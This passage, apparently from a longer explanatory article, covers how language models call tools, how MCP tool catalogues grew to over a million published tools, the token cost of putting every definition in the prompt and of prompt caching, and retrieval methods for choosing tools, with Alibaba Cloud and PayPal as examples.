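# Language models and very large, changing collections of tools

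## How a language model calls a tool, and how tool collections grew

Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets a language model use other software to do what the model cannot do itself. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are fragments of words and the unit of billing. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. On its own, the model cannot look up today's weather, search a company's database or send an email. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that queries a weather service, that the model can request by name, with arguments that give the details.

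In early 2023, researchers gave models a handful of tools. By October 2026, a census of public code had found about 1.3 million. Many of these tools do the same job as others, and any of them may change without notice. There are several competing approaches to how a model should find and use the right tool in a collection of that size, but all of them build on the same basic exchange between a model and a program.

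### One call from start to finish

OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Function calling*, describes in five steps how an assistant handles a user's question about the weather in Paris.

First, the developer's application sends the model the user's question together with a list of tool definitions. A tool definition is the text that describes a tool to the model: its name, a description, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes, their types and which of them are compulsory. A weather tool might have this one:

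```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Look up the weather in a city right now",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string", "description": "For example: Paris, France" }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, the block of standing instructions in the prompt, using a syntax it has trained the model on. Each definition therefore takes up room in the context window, and the developer pays for it as input, whether or not the model calls the tool.

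Second, the model replies. It could answer in prose, but here it needs information it lacks, so it writes a structured call:

```json
{ "name": "get_weather", "arguments": { "city": "Paris, France" } }
```

At this point the model has only written text, and no function has run. In the third step, the application reads the name and the arguments and runs the matching function. That function usually sends a request to a weather company's API, a published interface that lets one program call another. One API may appear to the model as a single tool or as many. The function returns a small record, such as a temperature of 25 and the unit C. In the fourth step, the application sends the model a second request containing the definitions, the original question, the call, the result, and an identifier that ties the result to the call. In the fifth step, the model either writes an answer telling the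 user that it is 25 degrees in Paris or writes another call, and the cycle starts again.

An agent is a model run in a loop, where it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next until the task is finished. Since each request repeats what came before, the tool list stays in the prompt throughout. In a task with ten successive calls, the model receives the list eleven times.

The model also has no information about a newly supplied tool beyond its definition and whatever the tool returns. OpenAI's guide therefore recommends an "intern test", which checks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the text that the model gets. If the definition leaves out a limit, or lists an argument that the weather company has since dropped, the model can write a correctly formatted call that fails or returns the wrong thing.

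### The Model Context Protocol

In the Paris example, one developer wrote both the tool definition and the function behind it, inside a single application. Most tool integration worked this way until late 2024. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud runs for its customers. It reports that connecting M model providers or frameworks to N tools took on the order of M × N separate adapters. With a shared format, each provider, framework or tool implements the format once, so the work falls to M + N implementations. For M = 10 and N = 100, that means 110 implementations instead of about 1,000 adapters.

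The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to models, became the dominant shared format. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through MCP. The application on the model's side, called the host, keeps a client for each server it connects to.

Two messages do most of the work. The client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns the definitions of its tools, with the same three parts as above. The host puts those definitions in the prompt. When the model writes a call, the client passes it on as `tools/call`:

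```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "get_weather", "arguments": { "city": "Paris, France" } }
}
```

The server runs the function and returns the result, typically as text, with a flag that marks failure. The host translates between the protocol and the model, which receives definitions and results in its prompt, exactly as in the hand-built case.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines two kinds of errors. A protocol error means the request itself was bad, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist, and models seldom recover from these errors. A tool execution error comes from the tool and includes a readable explanation, such as that a departure date must be in the future. Clients should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again.

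Several other provisions matter once collections grow large. When its tools change, a server that supports change notifications should send one so that the client can request the list again. Each list now carries an expiry time (five minutes in the specification's example), so clients can keep a copy until then. Servers should return their tools in a fixed order, because model providers can reuse earlier computation when the beginning of a prompt has not changed. A tool's name need only be unique within its server, so if two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the host has to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix.

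MCP "standardizes interoperability rather than meaning", as Li and colleagues put it. Under MCP, fifty servers can offer the same function under fifty names with fifty slightly different schemas. The protocol's change notification covers only the list of tools, so it does not apply when a tool starts to behave differently but its definition stays the same.

### From five tools to a standard

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, used five tools: a question-answering system, a calculator limited to the four basic operations, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English and a calendar that returned the current date. Unlike in the loop above, the model received no tool definitions when it ran, because it had learned the five tools in training.

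The researchers, most of them at Meta, wrote a few example calls for each tool and used these to prompt GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert possible calls into a large body of ordinary text. They executed all of the calls and kept only the useful ones, and they had a precise test for usefulness. Take a call at position *i* in a text. Let L⁺ be the model's prediction error on the next few tokens when it has seen both the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the error without that help, taking the smaller of two cases, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The call stays in the text if

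L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold set separately for each tool. In a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 people passing a test, a calculator result of 0.29 makes the following "29%" much easier to predict, so that call survives. A call to the calendar at the same spot would not. The researchers then trained GPT-J further on the text with the surviving calls in place. When the finished model wrote the symbol that comes before a tool's result, the software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model carry on.

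On three sets of questions that asked for a missing fact, Toolformer beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. But its set of tools was fixed in advance. Adding a sixth tool would have required new example calls, newly annotated text and another round of training, which is a modest amount of work for one more calculator but a great deal for a collection that grows every day.

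On 23 March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected its chatbot ChatGPT to outside services. SiliconANGLE (2023) counted nearly a dozen companies at the launch, including Instacart, whose plugin ordered groceries. Neowin's *OpenAI has implemented initial support for plugins in ChatGPT* quoted the company as expecting open standards to emerge for the interfaces that applications offer to AI. A competitor released such a standard twenty months later.

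In June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a request needed a function and to write a call that fitted the function's schema. The training taught a general skill, and developers supplied the particular tools in the prompt, so adding a tool now meant adding a paragraph of text. The number of tools was now limited by space in the prompt rather than by training. The standard GPT-3.5 had a context window of about 4,000 tokens, and the new long version had 16,000, or about 20 pages.

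Researchers began to assemble collections far too big for such a window. For *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,645 API calls, each of which loads a machine-learning model from one of three public libraries: 925 from HuggingFace, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 94 from Torch Hub. HuggingFace alone hosted about 204,000 models at the time, and the researchers took only the 20 most downloaded in each category. ToolLLM, also from 2023, collected about 16,000 web APIs.

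MCP began in the summer of 2024. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) recount in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that David Soria Parra proposed the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers, his colleague at the AI company Anthropic, and that the two spent the next few months building it. Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024. The first specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), already had the list and call messages in their present form, with a weather tool as the example. Support for servers reached over the internet arrived in March 2025. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, so that no single company would control it. A major revision in July 2026 made the protocol stateless, meaning each request carries all the information needed to handle it, so any copy of a server can answer.

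### How large the collections are now

The most quoted numbers measure quite different things, and none of them is a count of tools in use.

Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Programmers use these code libraries to build MCP servers and clients. The total covers the Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby versions, and it counts package downloads, not servers or people. Automated build systems may download the same package every time they run, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads. The trend is still informative, since such repetition alone would hardly explain a rise of more than sevenfold in a year. In July, the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) put the monthly figure at close to half a billion, for a slightly different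 set of languages.

The best source for the number of tools is Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They collected 368,754 valid listings from 17 online marketplaces for MCP servers. Many servers appear in several marketplaces, and merging duplicates left 124,267 distinct projects. They then used software to extract 1,328,233 tool specifications from the source code of 110,482 of these projects, in seven programming languages, or about twelve per project. This figure counts published tools, but reading code does not establish that a server runs, that its tools work or that anyone has connected a model to it.

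Many listings appear not to lead to a usable tool. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, examined six marketplaces and found 8,401 valid projects among 17,630 entries. The rest included placeholders, inactive copies and projects with no runnable code. Of the valid servers, 21.9% had gone more than a year without an update. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found 148,919 distinct repositories related to MCP on the code-hosting site GitHub. They removed those that were empty, had no code or showed no recent activity, then kept only those with at least one of the following: three stars from other users, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. That left 33,319, fewer than a quarter. Neither filter measures quality, and a tool that one person built for one company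 could be excellent and still fail the second. Even so, a catalogue drawn from everything listed will contain many tools that nobody maintains.

Ordinary web APIs are a much older supply of tools than MCP. Programmers often describe them in OpenAPI, a format for listing an API's operations in a file that software can read. In *APIstic*, Serbout and Pautasso (2024) collected 1,275,568 valid descriptions from public sources, with data up to January 2024. Li and colleagues cite this work for their estimate of about a million API servers, but the data support a lower number. Only 856,259 of the files are distinct, and the 887,775 files from GitHub include successive versions of the same API, so they cover only 269,082 APIs. Counting each GitHub API once gives a total of roughly 620,000, and some of those are early sketches that never became working services.

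The number is too low in another respect, because one description can cover many operations. The Alibaba Cloud system turns every operation into a separate tool, and Li and colleagues estimate that their company alone exposes between 10,000 and 100,000 operations. MCP so far covers only some of the operations that companies expose. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official MCP servers, of which 89% relied at least partly on an existing web API. The typical server in that study offered only 19% of the operations available to it.

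Figures on use are scarcer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August 2026, ChatGPT users were generating 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, and that the number more than doubled during August. The foundation gives no starting figure, so the absolute volume is unknown. The number of different tools used is also unknown, and a few popular servers could account for most of the traffic. One of them may be the email service Resend, which passed a million MCP calls in a month. The size of the published supply and the growth in use are well documented, but the share of published tools that people use is not.

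### The problem as Gorilla's researchers put it in 2023

Patil and colleagues anticipated this growth when most applications still had only a few tools. They wrote that earlier work had considered small, well-documented sets of APIs that fit easily into a prompt. They expected models to face "potentially millions of changing APIs" and drew three conclusions from this.

The full set of tools would no longer fit in one context window. Context windows have since become much larger, but the collections have grown too. At a modest 100 tokens per specification, the 1.3 million specifications that Tang and colleagues found would take up about 130 million tokens, or 130 context windows of a million tokens each.

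Many tools would overlap, with subtle differences in what they can do. The libraries that Patil and colleagues used already included more than 40 models for classifying images. A user might want one with fewer than 10 million parameters and at least 70% accuracy on a standard test, so a language model that chose a classifier without checking these requirements could easily choose the wrong one.

The field would also need new benchmarks, partly because tools overlapped. If forty tools can do a job, an evaluator who checks only that the job got done cannot tell which tool the model called or whether that tool met the user's conditions. Patil and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the structure of each call a model wrote with the calls in their collection. This also let them distinguish calls to the wrong API from calls to an API that does not exist.

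Since then developers and researchers have tried five main answers to the problem:

- put every definition in the prompt anyway, and rely on larger context windows and better models;
- add a retriever, a search component separate from the model, which ranks the tools against the user's request and shows the model only the best matches;
- give the model a search tool, so that it can look up other tools as the work goes on;
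- train knowledge of the tools into the model, as Toolformer did with five;
- have the model write programs and get by with a few general tools, such as one that runs code.

Many systems combine two or more of these. The people who build them disagree on four points. The first is whether a long list of tools still misleads the strongest models or only costs more. The second is whether agents fail mainly because they can't find the right tool or because they misuse it once they have it, since better search helps only with finding it. The third is how a model should choose among tools that do the same job and have nearly identical descriptions. The fourth is what a system should do when a tool has changed since the model learned it or the search index recorded it, especially if the tool still accepts the old calls but does something different without warning.

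## Putting every tool definition in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model many tools is to send every definition with every request and let the model choose. MCP hosts do this unless their developers build something else. This is often the best approach for a few dozen tools, but larger collections cause problems that prompt caching, the usual remedy, only partly solves.

### The case for the full list

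Every other approach hides most of the tools from the model and has to find the right ones for each task. If the search misses a tool that the task needs, the model cannot call it. Search also tends to match the wording of a request, which may not mention every tool needed. Li and colleagues, whose gateway at Alibaba Cloud retrieves a few tools per request, give the example of a load balancer, which spreads traffic over several machines. A customer can usually create one only after setting up a private network and a switch inside it, but someone who asks for a load balancer mentions neither. A model given the whole list has all three tools and can work out the order in which to call them.

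The full list also lets the model compare tools. If a library has forty image classifiers, the model can check each one against the user's limits on size and accuracy, instead of choosing the best from a subset of five.

Strong models cope well with lists of moderate length. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) describe a server through which a language model flies a drone by calling tools. Every request includes the definitions of all 98 tools, about 23,000 tokens. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI flew simulated missions this way on two kinds of autopilot software. On six routine missions, eight models passed at least 90% of their trials with one autopilot and seven did with the other. These counts ignore whether the drone hovered for ten seconds, as the first mission required. With the hover included, only one model reaches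 90% with the first autopilot and three with the second, but the researchers attribute this to the models having no clock, which a shorter list would not fix.

The companies that sell the models still recommend the full list in some cases. OpenAI's developer guide *Tool search* advises loading every definition at the start when the set of functions is small or when most tasks need them. It warns that searching for tools adds a step and works only if the model finds the relevant one. By default, OpenAI's Agents API, its service for running agents, loads the full definitions of functions that the developer has written, but holds back those of MCP tools where the model supports searching for them. One plausible reason is that a developer who writes a function has already decided that the agent needs it, whereas an MCP server supplies all its tools.

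Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* suggests moving away from including every tool definition in the prompt once the definitions exceed 10,000 tokens or there are ten or more tools. It describes the change as less beneficial when definitions are compact or every session uses all of the tools.

### What caching does to the price

Anthropic's example of an ordinary set-up has five MCP servers: GitHub for code, Slack for messages, and Sentry, Grafana and Splunk for monitoring software. Their 58 tool definitions take about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything. An agent that makes ten successive tool calls sends the definitions eleven times, for a total of 605,000 tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, the definitions alone would cost $4.84.

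Prompt caching changes this calculation. A model computes intermediate numbers for each token of a prompt and uses them as it reads and writes further text. The provider can save these numbers for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins in the same way. The match must be exact, and as OpenAI explains, a change at any point prevents reuse of everything after it. Tool definitions sit near the front of the prompt, ahead of the developer's instructions and the conversation, so a stable list is well placed for reuse.

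Both companies charge somewhat more than the normal rate to save text for the first time and much less to read it back. With the shortest storage period, saving costs 1.25 times the normal input price on recent models. If reading costs a fraction *r* of the normal price, then sending the same list *n* times costs

1.25 + *r*(*n* − 1)

times the price of sending it once, instead of *n* times. On most of OpenAI's recent models *r* is 0.1, so ten requests cost 2.15 times the price of one. On GPT-6.2 Astra *r* is 0.05, and the figure falls to 1.70. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude Fable 5.2 charges $10 per million tokens to save and $0.20 to read, which makes *r* 0.025. The eleven-request task then costs 66 cents for definitions instead of $4.84. Once the list is in the cache, each further request adds about one cent.

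Caching also saves time, because the model can skip work it has already done. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching cuts the wait for the first word of a reply by up to 80%.

These discounts have made some well-known complaints about cost outdated. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) describes a "Tools Tax", in which an agent with 120 tools of 395 tokens each processes about 1.42 million tokens of definitions over 30 turns. On Claude Fable 5.2 that would cost $11.38 without caching and about 75 cents with it. One of the paper's formulas also compares this running total with the size of the context window, which overstates how much of the window the definitions fill. Each request contains the list once, so the definitions take up 47,400 tokens of the window on every turn.

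### How much room the definitions take

Tool definitions vary a good deal in length. Anthropic's 58 tools average about 950 tokens each, but the 11 Slack tools among them average about 1,900. Sadani and Kumar, who collected counts from public audits, list a Slack server with 10 to 15 tools that takes only about 2,000 tokens in total. Some developers could therefore save a lot of space by writing shorter definitions.

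| Collection | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control | 98 | 23,000 | 235 | Ramos Silva and Burke |
| GitHub's full MCP server | 93 | 55,000 | 590 | Sadani and Kumar |
| Five common MCP servers | 58 | 55,000 | 950 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba Cloud operations | 372 | 506,000 | 1,360 | Li and colleagues |

The Alibaba Cloud figure includes the rest of the prompt, but definitions make up nearly all of it.

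At 950 tokens each, the 1.3 million published MCP tools would take up about 1.26 billion tokens, or more than a thousand context windows of a million tokens. The earlier estimate of 130 windows assumed 100 tokens per tool, but real definitions tend to be longer. Even if a large enough window existed, putting the list in the cache would cost about $12,600 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, and reading it back would cost another $252 per request. Context windows have grown about 250-fold since the standard GPT-3.5 of 2023, which had 4,000 tokens, and would have to grow more than a thousandfold again to fit the list.

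A single company makes a fairer test, because nobody needs to connect one agent to every published tool. Li and colleagues counted 23,284 operations, each a potential tool, across 319 Alibaba Cloud services. At 1,360 tokens each, the definitions would total about 32 million tokens. One service, a security product, has 921 operations.

They also measured how many of their tools would fill the context window of each of six models, most of them from late 2025. Separately, they gave an agent 60 network management tools and estimated the price of a task that took about ten rounds, with caching from the second round on.

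| Model | Context window (tokens) | Tools that fill it | Tokens per round with 60 tools | Cost of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 million | 774 | 65,016 | $0.06 |
| Qwen-Plus | 1 million | 627 | 79,947 | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 270 | 27,100 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3-Max | 256,000 | 198 | 80,085 | $0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 125 | 92,924 | $1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 98 | 77,564 | $0.41 |

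None of the six could hold the security product's 921 tools. Even at 774 tools, Gemini's window would have no room left for the conversation, tool results or the model's reasoning, so the practical limit is lower.

The same 60 tools take more than three times as many tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 as on GPT-5.2, because each company's models break text into tokens differently. Similarly, a list of 120 network tools takes over 166,000 tokens on the two Qwen models and about 56,000 on the model that uses the fewest. The GPT-5.2 row seems inconsistent. At roughly 450 tokens per tool, a window of 400,000 tokens should hold almost 900 tools, but the row lists 270. The two measurements used different sets of tools, but for the other five models they agree to within about a fifth, so the true capacity of GPT-5.2 may be well above the published number.

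A similar problem arose at the payments company PayPal. Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026) report in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* that every agent conversation there used to begin with 140,200 tokens of tool definitions. These filled 70.1% of a 200,000-token window, leaving about 60,000 tokens for the user's request and all of the work. They give 140,200 tokens as the size of the whole catalogue of more than 2,000 tools, but that would be only about 70 tokens per tool. They also report that five retrieved definitions take about 2,500 tokens, and at 500 tokens each the full catalogue would need about a million. The 140,200 tokens more likely covered part of the catalogue or a shortened form of it. PayPal has since replaced the list with a search system, which goes back to the full list if its search index is missing.

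A tool list that causes no problems for a large model can be too much for a small one. Ramos Silva and Burke also ran small models with a 32,768-token context window on a laptop, and the 98 drone tools filled 60 to 73% of the window in the first request. In the scored trials, 39 of those tools were never called by any model. Assuming average length, their definitions took up about 9,000 tokens of every request.

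They then tested whether a shorter list would help three of these models. The first request shrank from over 20,000 tokens to around 6,000 with a fixed set of 25 tools, and to around 1,600 when the model searched for tools instead. Two of the three models replied sooner. Out of 15 trials in each condition, Qwen 2.5 7B passed 4 with the full list, 2 with the fixed set and 4 with search. Gemma 4 E4B passed 2, 8 and 5, and Llama 3.1 8B failed every trial. Only Gemma's result with the fixed set counted as an improvement by the researchers' own measure, and they attributed part of it to timing. The full list took up most of a small context window, but the models failed mainly because of their own errors. With so few trials, the test could have missed a modest benefit from shortening the list.

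### Slow replies and missing calls

Long lists also slow the model down. With 120 tools, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-Max took more than 100 seconds to read the prompt, choose a tool and write its arguments. With 180 tools, it took more than 200 seconds. Those delays are probably longer than a person would wait for an assistant to look something up.

These times depend heavily on the model and on how its provider runs it. In another of their tests, a different Qwen model took 55.7 seconds on average with 372 tools, about three times as many. When their gateway cut the list to 15 tools beforehand, the same model took 6.2 seconds, so the long list caused most of the delay. Caching should shorten the delay on later requests, but the provider still has to process the whole list on the first request and whenever the cached copy has expired.

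Li and colleagues also report that as they lengthened the list, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. The model also chose wrong tools and wrote malformed calls more often. They compare this to the finding that language models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text. The newest models may be less prone to the problem, but tests of accuracy at different list lengths have given conflicting results on how much of it remains.

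### What caching leaves unrepaired

Caching does not free space in the context window, because tokens read from the cache count toward the window like any others, according to Anthropic's guide to context windows. PayPal's 140,200 tokens would take up 70.1% of the window even if they cost a fortieth of the full price. Saha and colleagues argue that caching also cannot improve accuracy, since the model still has the entire catalogue in its prompt on every request. They base their claim that the catalogue harms accuracy on earlier research about long documents rather than a comparison on their own tools.

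A long list can even raise the price of everything else in the prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs more per token when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached ones. The input price rises from $0.10 to $0.50 per million tokens and the output price from $0.50 to $2.50. With a list the size of PayPal's, every request would fall in the higher band, however short the user's question.

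The discount also depends on frequent reuse. Anthropic's cache keeps text for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it, and OpenAI's recent models keep it for at least 30 minutes. Both companies charge more to save text for longer. If a user comes back after the text has expired, the application pays to save it again. Sending a tool list only once costs 25% more with caching than without.

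Editing a single tool definition can undo the saving from caching for the whole conversation. Anthropic's cache covers tools first, then the developer's instructions, then the messages, and a change at one level invalidates everything after it. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* lists a modified tool definition as the change that invalidates the entire cache. Suppose an agent on Claude Fable 5.2 has built up 200,000 tokens of definitions and conversation, which cost 4 cents to read from the cache. If one server then rewords one description, the next request has to save all 200,000 tokens again, which costs $2.

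Longer lists change more often. If each definition changed once a year, a list of 58 tools would change about every six days, and a list of 1,000 tools about every nine hours. With a storage period of five minutes, the first rate hardly matters, and even the second would interrupt only some long sessions. More often, the application itself changes the list by connecting another server or swapping tools between steps. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the tool definitions share the first part of the prompt with the core instructions. Anthropic notes that changing the set of loaded definitions invalidates the stored copy of everything after them.

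OpenAI advises developers to keep the tool list and its order fixed. If a step should use only a few tools, the application can name them in a setting called `allowed_tools` and leave all the definitions in place. This preserves the discount, but the definitions of the forbidden tools still take up space. Removing them would free the space but lose the cached copy of everything that follows. Both companies now let applications avoid this tradeoff by leaving most definitions out at the start and adding each one to the end of the conversation when the model needs it, so the earlier text stays cached.

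## Having a separate retriever pick the tools

When an application leaves most tool definitions out of the prompt, a retriever can choose which ones to include. It compares the request with every tool in the catalogue and passes only the closest matches to the model, which might see 15 definitions out of 3,600. The method comes from document search, and engineers had used most of its parts for years before language models began to call tools.

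### How a retriever builds a shortlist

Before any request arrives, software turns each tool definition into a short text and stores it in an index. Saha and colleagues, who built PayPal's search system, include the tool's name, description and parameters, along with its server's name and description. The server's description helps with requests that mention a field of work instead of a particular action.

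When a request comes in, the retriever gives every text a score. The older way of scoring is BM25, a formula that measures overlap in wording. For each word *w* in the request, it adds

IDF(*w*) × *f*(*a* + 1) / (*f* + *a*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

to the tool's score. Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the tool's text, *L* is the length of that text divided by the average length, and *a* and *b* are constants that the developer sets. IDF(*w*), the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few tools contain. A rare word such as "invoice" therefore counts for more than "get", and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before.

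BM25 works well when a request contains a tool's exact name or a technical term, but badly when the user and the developer use different words for the same thing. Embeddings help with that. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. PayPal's embeddings have 3,072 numbers each. The retriever computes an embedding for the request and ranks the tools by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. One of PayPal's test requests was to send a Slack message, but the company uses Microsoft Teams, and no tool description contains the word "Slack". The embedding search still found `teams_send_message`.

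Many systems run both searches and merge the results, which is called hybrid retrieval. PayPal and Alibaba Cloud merge them with reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each tool's position in the two lists, not its scores. PayPal sets the method's constant to 60, so a tool's combined score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over both lists.

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks, "Has order 4417 shipped yet?" The shop has a tool called `get_order_status`, described as "Report where a parcel is between dispatch and delivery", and another called `get_order_details`, described as "Show the items in an order and the address they shipped to". The second description happens to contain both "order" and "shipped", so BM25 prefers it. The embedding search prefers the right tool. The ranks might look like this:

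| Tool | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order_details` | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| `get_order_status` | 4 | 1 | 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.0320 |

The retriever ranks the wrong tool first by a narrow margin. The model cannot answer the question if the application shows it only that tool. With the top five, it has the descriptions of both the right tool and the wrong one and can choose between them.

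The usual measure of a retriever's success is recall at *k*, the share of needed tools that appear among the first *k* results. In the example, recall at 1 is 0 and recall at 2 is 1. If a task needs three tools and the first 15 results include two of them, recall at 15 is two-thirds. A stricter measure, completeness at *k*, counts a request as a success only if the first *k* results include every needed tool.

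PayPal's system made a similar mistake on a request to schedule a meeting and send invitations. All five tools it returned were calendar tools, but it ranked `respond_to_meeting` first and `create_event` second, because the description of `respond_to_meeting` used words close to those in the request.

### Training a retriever on 16,000 web APIs

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built one of the first retrievers trained specifically for tools. They collected 53,190 web APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and kept 16,464 after filtering out unreliable ones. They then gave ChatGPT small groups of these APIs and had it write requests that would need them. This produced nearly 200,000 requests, each labelled with the APIs it called for.

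They used these pairs to train a network to place each request's embedding close to those of its own APIs and far from those of others. Kong, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *TPTU-v2*, trained a retriever at the AI company SenseTime in much the same way. For each request, their training minimised

−log( e^*p* / (e^*p* + Σ e^*n*) ),

where *p* is the cosine similarity between the request and a correct API, and the sum runs over the similarities *n* between the request and incorrect ones. The value falls as *p* rises and as each *n* drops.

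Qin and colleagues scored their retriever with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant results are nearer the top. On the first five results, the retriever scored 84.9, compared with 45.4 for a general embedding model from OpenAI and 17.0 for BM25.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether retrieval hurt the model's performance. They gave ToolLLaMA, a small model they had trained to call APIs, either the retriever's top five APIs or the reference APIs, which ChatGPT had been given when it wrote the request. ToolLLaMA completed 67.3% of requests with the retrieved APIs and 66.7% with the reference APIs. The researchers explain that other APIs could often replace those in the reference set, and that some worked better.

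The gain of 0.6 points is too small to show that retrieval was better. Across the six groups of test requests, the retrieved APIs did better in three and worse in three, with differences from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 8.5. The near-tie suggests that many requests had more than one suitable API. If so, recall measured against a fixed answer list is too low, because an equally good substitute counts as a miss.

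The retriever's advantage depended on the collection it was trained on. Li and colleagues tested it on ToolBench, the collection Qin and colleagues had built, and on 3,616 Alibaba Cloud tools. It found the right tool almost every time on ToolBench, but its recall at 15 on the Alibaba Cloud tools was 78.6%, lower than that of an off-the-shelf embedding model. Li and colleagues consider retraining impractical for a catalogue that changes continuously, because each update would require new training data and another deployment.

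### Why document search transfers poorly to tools

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, measured how well general search models find tools. Their benchmark, ToolRet, combines 34 existing datasets into 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools. The best general model, which does well on standard tests of document search, had an nDCG of only 33.8 over the first ten results. BM25 averaged 22.3, and it found every needed tool within the first ten results for only about 22% of tasks.

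They give two reasons. The first is that requests share little wording with the definitions of the tools they need. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.06, compared with 0.11 to 0.34 in four standard collections for document search. A document that answers a question often repeats some of the question's words, whereas a tool's definition describes an operation. The second is that the models had learned a different task. A search model trained on questions and passages learns to find text that contains an answer, but a weather tool's definition does not contain today's weather. Many tool tasks also need several tools, and finding one does little to help find the others.

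Part of the low score may come from the benchmark. ToolRet merges identical sets of tools, but different datasets can still contain separate tools that do the same job. A retriever gets no credit for returning one of these in place of the tool labeled correct.

Training on tools helped, but apparently only when the training data was broad. COLT, a retriever trained on earlier tool datasets, averaged 19.3, worse than BM25. Shi and colleagues then assembled more than 200,000 training examples, each with ten wrong tools that a strong general model had ranked highly, so the retriever had to learn finer distinctions. Retrievers trained on these examples found tools much more reliably, and agents that used them completed more tasks.

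Shi and colleagues found that agents on ToolBench did substantially worse with retrieved tools than with the official ones. Qin and colleagues had reported the opposite on the same collection, probably because they used a retriever trained on ToolBench, while Shi and colleagues used general retrievers.

### Retrieval at Alibaba Cloud and PayPal

Alibaba Cloud's gateway, which sits between customers' agents and the company's tools, combines BM25 with embeddings and gets much better results without any special training. When Li and colleagues tested it on 3,616 tools, the right tool was among the first 15 results for 98.2% of requests, compared with 83.1% for embeddings alone and 67.7% for BM25 alone. Users often repeat the technical names of cloud tools exactly, so word matching catches many tools that the embedding search misses. On ToolBench, where descriptions are more generic, the combination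 added only two points.

The search takes about a quarter of a second. Shortening the list from 372 tool definitions to 15 made the model about nine times faster and cut average token use from about 506,000 to 21,200. With 60 tools, each request used about 80,000 tokens and took more than twice as long as with 15.

Customers sometimes entered only an identifier, such as the code for a virtual machine, which gave the search almost nothing to match against tool descriptions written in ordinary language. In one log of real requests, recall at 15 was 80.8%. Li and colleagues first had a language model rewrite each request before the search, but recall rose only to 82.4%, because the model did not know what Alibaba Cloud's identifiers looked like. When they added hand-written rules linking identifier patterns to resource types, recall reached 99.5%. Another model then extracted such rules from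 the tool descriptions, and recall rose to 99.7%. Each rewrite requires a call to a language model before the search, so retrieval loses some of the speed and predictability that make it attractive.

PayPal's evidence is thinner. Saha and colleagues tested 49 requests on the company's live catalogue of about 2,000 tools and left out four for which it had no suitable tool. A relevant tool was among the first five results for 43 of the remaining 45, and first for 38. Leaving out the four is fair when measuring recall, but a retriever that always returns its five closest matches will return five wrong tools for each of them, and the model has to recognise that none fits. Saha and colleagues point out that a badly written description makes a tool hard to find by any method, and that their system cannot detect such descriptions.

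In both companies' systems, the model starts the search by calling a tool. PayPal's agents therefore begin with two tool definitions, one for searching and one for running the tools it finds. These take up about 1,300 tokens, compared with 140,200 for the old list.

### Chance, and how many tools to show

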